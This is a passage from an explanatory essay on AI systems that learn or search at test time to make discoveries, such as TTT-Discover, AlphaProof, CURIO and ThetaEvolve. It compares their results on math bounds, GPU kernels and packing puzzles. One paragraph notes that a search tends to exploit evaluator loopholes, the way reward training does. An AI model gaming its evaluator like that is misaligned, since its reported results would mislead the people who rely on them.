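| Training on variants | 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Putnam is a competition for university students. The two methods in the table didn't use equal amounts of computation, since 500 days is 1,000 times as long as 12 hours. Search gained about 4 percentage points on the IMO problems for each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, 500 days of search would have solved about 56%, not far below the 58.3% solved with the extra training. Search might well have levelled off much earlier, but we can't tell from these figures alone how much the extra training contributed.

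At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems it attempted, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems. Combinatorics was also its weakest subject on past problems, where it solved 20.3%, compared with 75.7% in number theory.

### Learning from one problem

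TTT-Discover, from January 2026, makes a more direct comparison possible. (TTT stands for test-time training, which means updating a model's weights while it works on the problem at hand.) Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, applied it to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one problem at a time. The method works like this:

1. The system picks eight starting points from its store of earlier solutions.
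2. The model writes 64 new attempts from each, 512 in total.
3. An evaluator scores the attempts, and the system adds them to the store.
4. The algorithm updates a small set of added weights so that the model produces more attempts like the best ones.
5. After 50 rounds, or 25,600 attempts, the system returns the best solution it has found.

Ordinary reward training tries to raise the average reward, but a discovery has to happen only once. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

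log E[exp(βR)]

where R is the reward, E is the average over attempts, and β controls how strongly the highest rewards count. Suppose a safe approach always earns 0.6, while a risky one earns 0.5 nine times out of ten and 1.0 once. The safe approach has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.55. With β at 10, however, the formula gives 6.0 for the safe approach and about 7.8 for the risky one, so training favours the risky one.

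The rule for picking starting points resembles AlphaGo Zero's, except that it ranks each solution by the best result obtained from it instead of the average. It can use the best result because, unlike in Go, there is no opponent whose replies could prevent a program from improving.

One test was a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. It asks how to divide the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups, A and B, so that no single difference between a number in A and a number in B occurs too often. The goal is to lower the known upper bound on a constant that describes the best possible division for large n:

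| Source of the bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.380924 |
| Best of 25,600 separate attempts by gpt-oss-120b | 0.380906 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 |

TTT-Discover's improvement on AlphaEvolve was 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's improvement on the human record. But gpt-oss-120b also beat AlphaEvolve without learning or building on earlier solutions. AlphaEvolve used older models, so a better model can apparently make up for a simpler search. The title of another paper, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), makes a similar point.

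The learning mattered more in a competition to write a fast GPU kernel, a program that carries out one operation on a graphics chip. The operation, TriMul, is part of the protein-structure system AlphaFold. On the official leaderboard for Nvidia's H100 chip, TTT-Discover's kernel took 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Every version made the same number of attempts, and the times come from their own equipment:

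| Starting point for each attempt | How the model learned | Fastest kernel (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | No learning | 5,352 |
| From scratch | From the average reward | 5,329 |
| From scratch | Favouring the best results | 5,274 |
| Earlier solutions | No learning | 2,061 |
| Earlier solutions | From the average reward | 1,986 |
| Earlier solutions | Favouring the best results | 1,203 |

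Building on earlier solutions made the largest difference, and learning did almost nothing without it. But search with a fixed model stopped improving while its best time was still well above the human record. Only versions that both built on earlier solutions and learned from the best results came close to the record or beat it. The table gives one run per version on one task, so the small differences may be due to chance.

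A run costs about $500. The method did not always set a record. On another mathematical bound, it reached 0.9591, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.9610 (higher is better), and its kernels for a second competition were no faster than the best human entry.

### What later versions improve

In TTT-Discover, one model chooses an idea and writes the whole program. If a good idea fails because of a coding error, the update discourages the idea as well as the faulty code. *PACEvolve++* and *Evolving in Thought Space*, both from 2026, split these jobs between two models. A small adviser model suggests what to change and learns from the results, while a stronger model with fixed weights writes the code.

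Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in Thought Space*, tested this on a puzzle that involves packing irregular pieces tightly. The adviser had 8 billion weights:

| Arrangement | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The small model learns and writes whole programs itself | 41.63 |
| An adviser that does not learn, with a strong programmer | 84.85 |
| An adviser that learns, with a strong programmer | 91.89 |

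The best human program scored 89.10. With gpt-oss-120b as the programmer, the arrangement scored 83.19 for about $120. TTT-Discover, which trained gpt-oss-120b itself, scored 83.72 for about $283. On TriMul, learning helped an adviser of the same size much less, cutting the time from 1,257 to 1,226 microseconds.

With a larger adviser, the time fell to 1,129 microseconds. Jiang and colleagues measured TTT-Discover's kernel at 1,262 microseconds on their own system, about 9% slower than its leaderboard time, so small differences between times from different systems are weak evidence that one kernel is faster.

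*PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks where checking one attempt takes minutes or hours, so a developer has time for only small groups of attempts. Late in a search, the attempts also tend to be slight variations on the same strong program, so their scores differ by little more than measurement noise. GRPO's division by the spread of the scores turns that noise into large updates. *PACEvolve++* drops the division early in the search and later gives credit for contributing to the best results found.

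A search can also abandon a promising direction because its first results are poor. *CURIO*, from October 2026, gives the model a small bonus for unusual choices whose consequences a second network finds hard to predict. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CURIO*, averaged three runs of each method with an 8-billion-weight model:

| Task | Best search with a fixed model | TTT-Discover | CURIO |
|---|---|---|---|
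| Erdős bound (lower is better) | 0.381002 | 0.380995 | 0.380932 |
| Matrix problem (higher is better) | 0.578 | 0.581 | 0.605 |
| Cleaning up gene data (higher is better) | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.717 |

On the gene data, TTT-Discover did clearly worse than search with a fixed model, so learning at test time can also hurt performance. *CURIO* wrote more varied programs than TTT-Discover, but the measure of variety compares features such as length and the characters used, so it cannot show that the programs contained more varied ideas.

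### When the loop works

All these systems depend on an evaluator that is hard to fool. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025), which combines AlphaEvolve's approach with reward training, says that such systems need an "unhackable evaluator". Even a small gap in the evaluator changes the problem. In one task, packing circles into a square, a common evaluator lets circles overlap by up to a millionth of a unit, so the researchers had to shrink their circles slightly to get a valid record. The search would tend to exploit a larger loophole, just as ordinary reward training does.

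A correct score can still measure the wrong thing. On the benchmark's own measures, TTT-Discover beat existing methods for cleaning up gene data. But Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the result, cautioned that better scores may not lead to new biological insight.

The loop also needs a way to measure progress before it succeeds. A kernel that takes 4,000 microseconds is better than one that takes 5,000, so the system can build on the faster one. A proof, like those in OpenAI's October 2026 release, is either valid or not, so the model learns nothing from a group of failed attempts. *CURIO* discards such groups, so its bonus does not help there. Yuksekgonul and colleagues accept that their method works only with graded rewards, and name pass-or-fail tasks as the most important next step. AlphaProof handles these tasks by practising on variants of the problem, but this works only if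 it can solve the variants and learn something relevant from them.

Finally, the proposals have to be good enough to start with. The small model that scored 41.63 on the packing puzzle had the same checker and number of attempts as the small adviser that helped to reach 91.89. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because self-play always produces a winner, but random text would almost never be a working program. But the proposer doesn't always have to be large. *ThetaEvolve* set new records on two mathematical problems with a model of only 8 billion weights.

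Many important tasks, such as writing essays and testing drugs, don't meet all of these conditions. Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems use a fixed library of known concepts, whereas research mathematics often requires new ones. A checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that a new definition will be useful.

### Whether learning at test time counts as training

These updates could count as training, since they use a reward to change weights. That would preserve the claim that a model cannot exceed what its training provides, but the claim would no longer limit what a model can do with a new problem, because learning from that problem would also be training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also question what counts as training, and give the example of a journey to work, which matters in itself but is also practice for later journeys.

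The defence also does not cover AlphaEvolve, which improves its results without changing any weights. Its database of programs carries discoveries from earlier attempts into later ones, which is part of what weight updates do in other systems.

Changing a model's weights can have effects that a database does not. In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang and colleagues took models trained on one problem, froze their weights, and used them on other problems. These models progressed faster than the originals, so they had learned something about improving programs in general, as well as a solution to one problem.

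Learning from the reward let gpt-oss-120b reach a 1,203-microsecond kernel on a budget of a few hundred dollars. The best kernel from 25,600 separate attempts took 5,352 microseconds, and search with a fixed model had stopped improving. A defender of premise 2 might still call this sharpening, since with enough attempts the model could in principle have written the faster kernel without learning. The experiment cannot rule that out.
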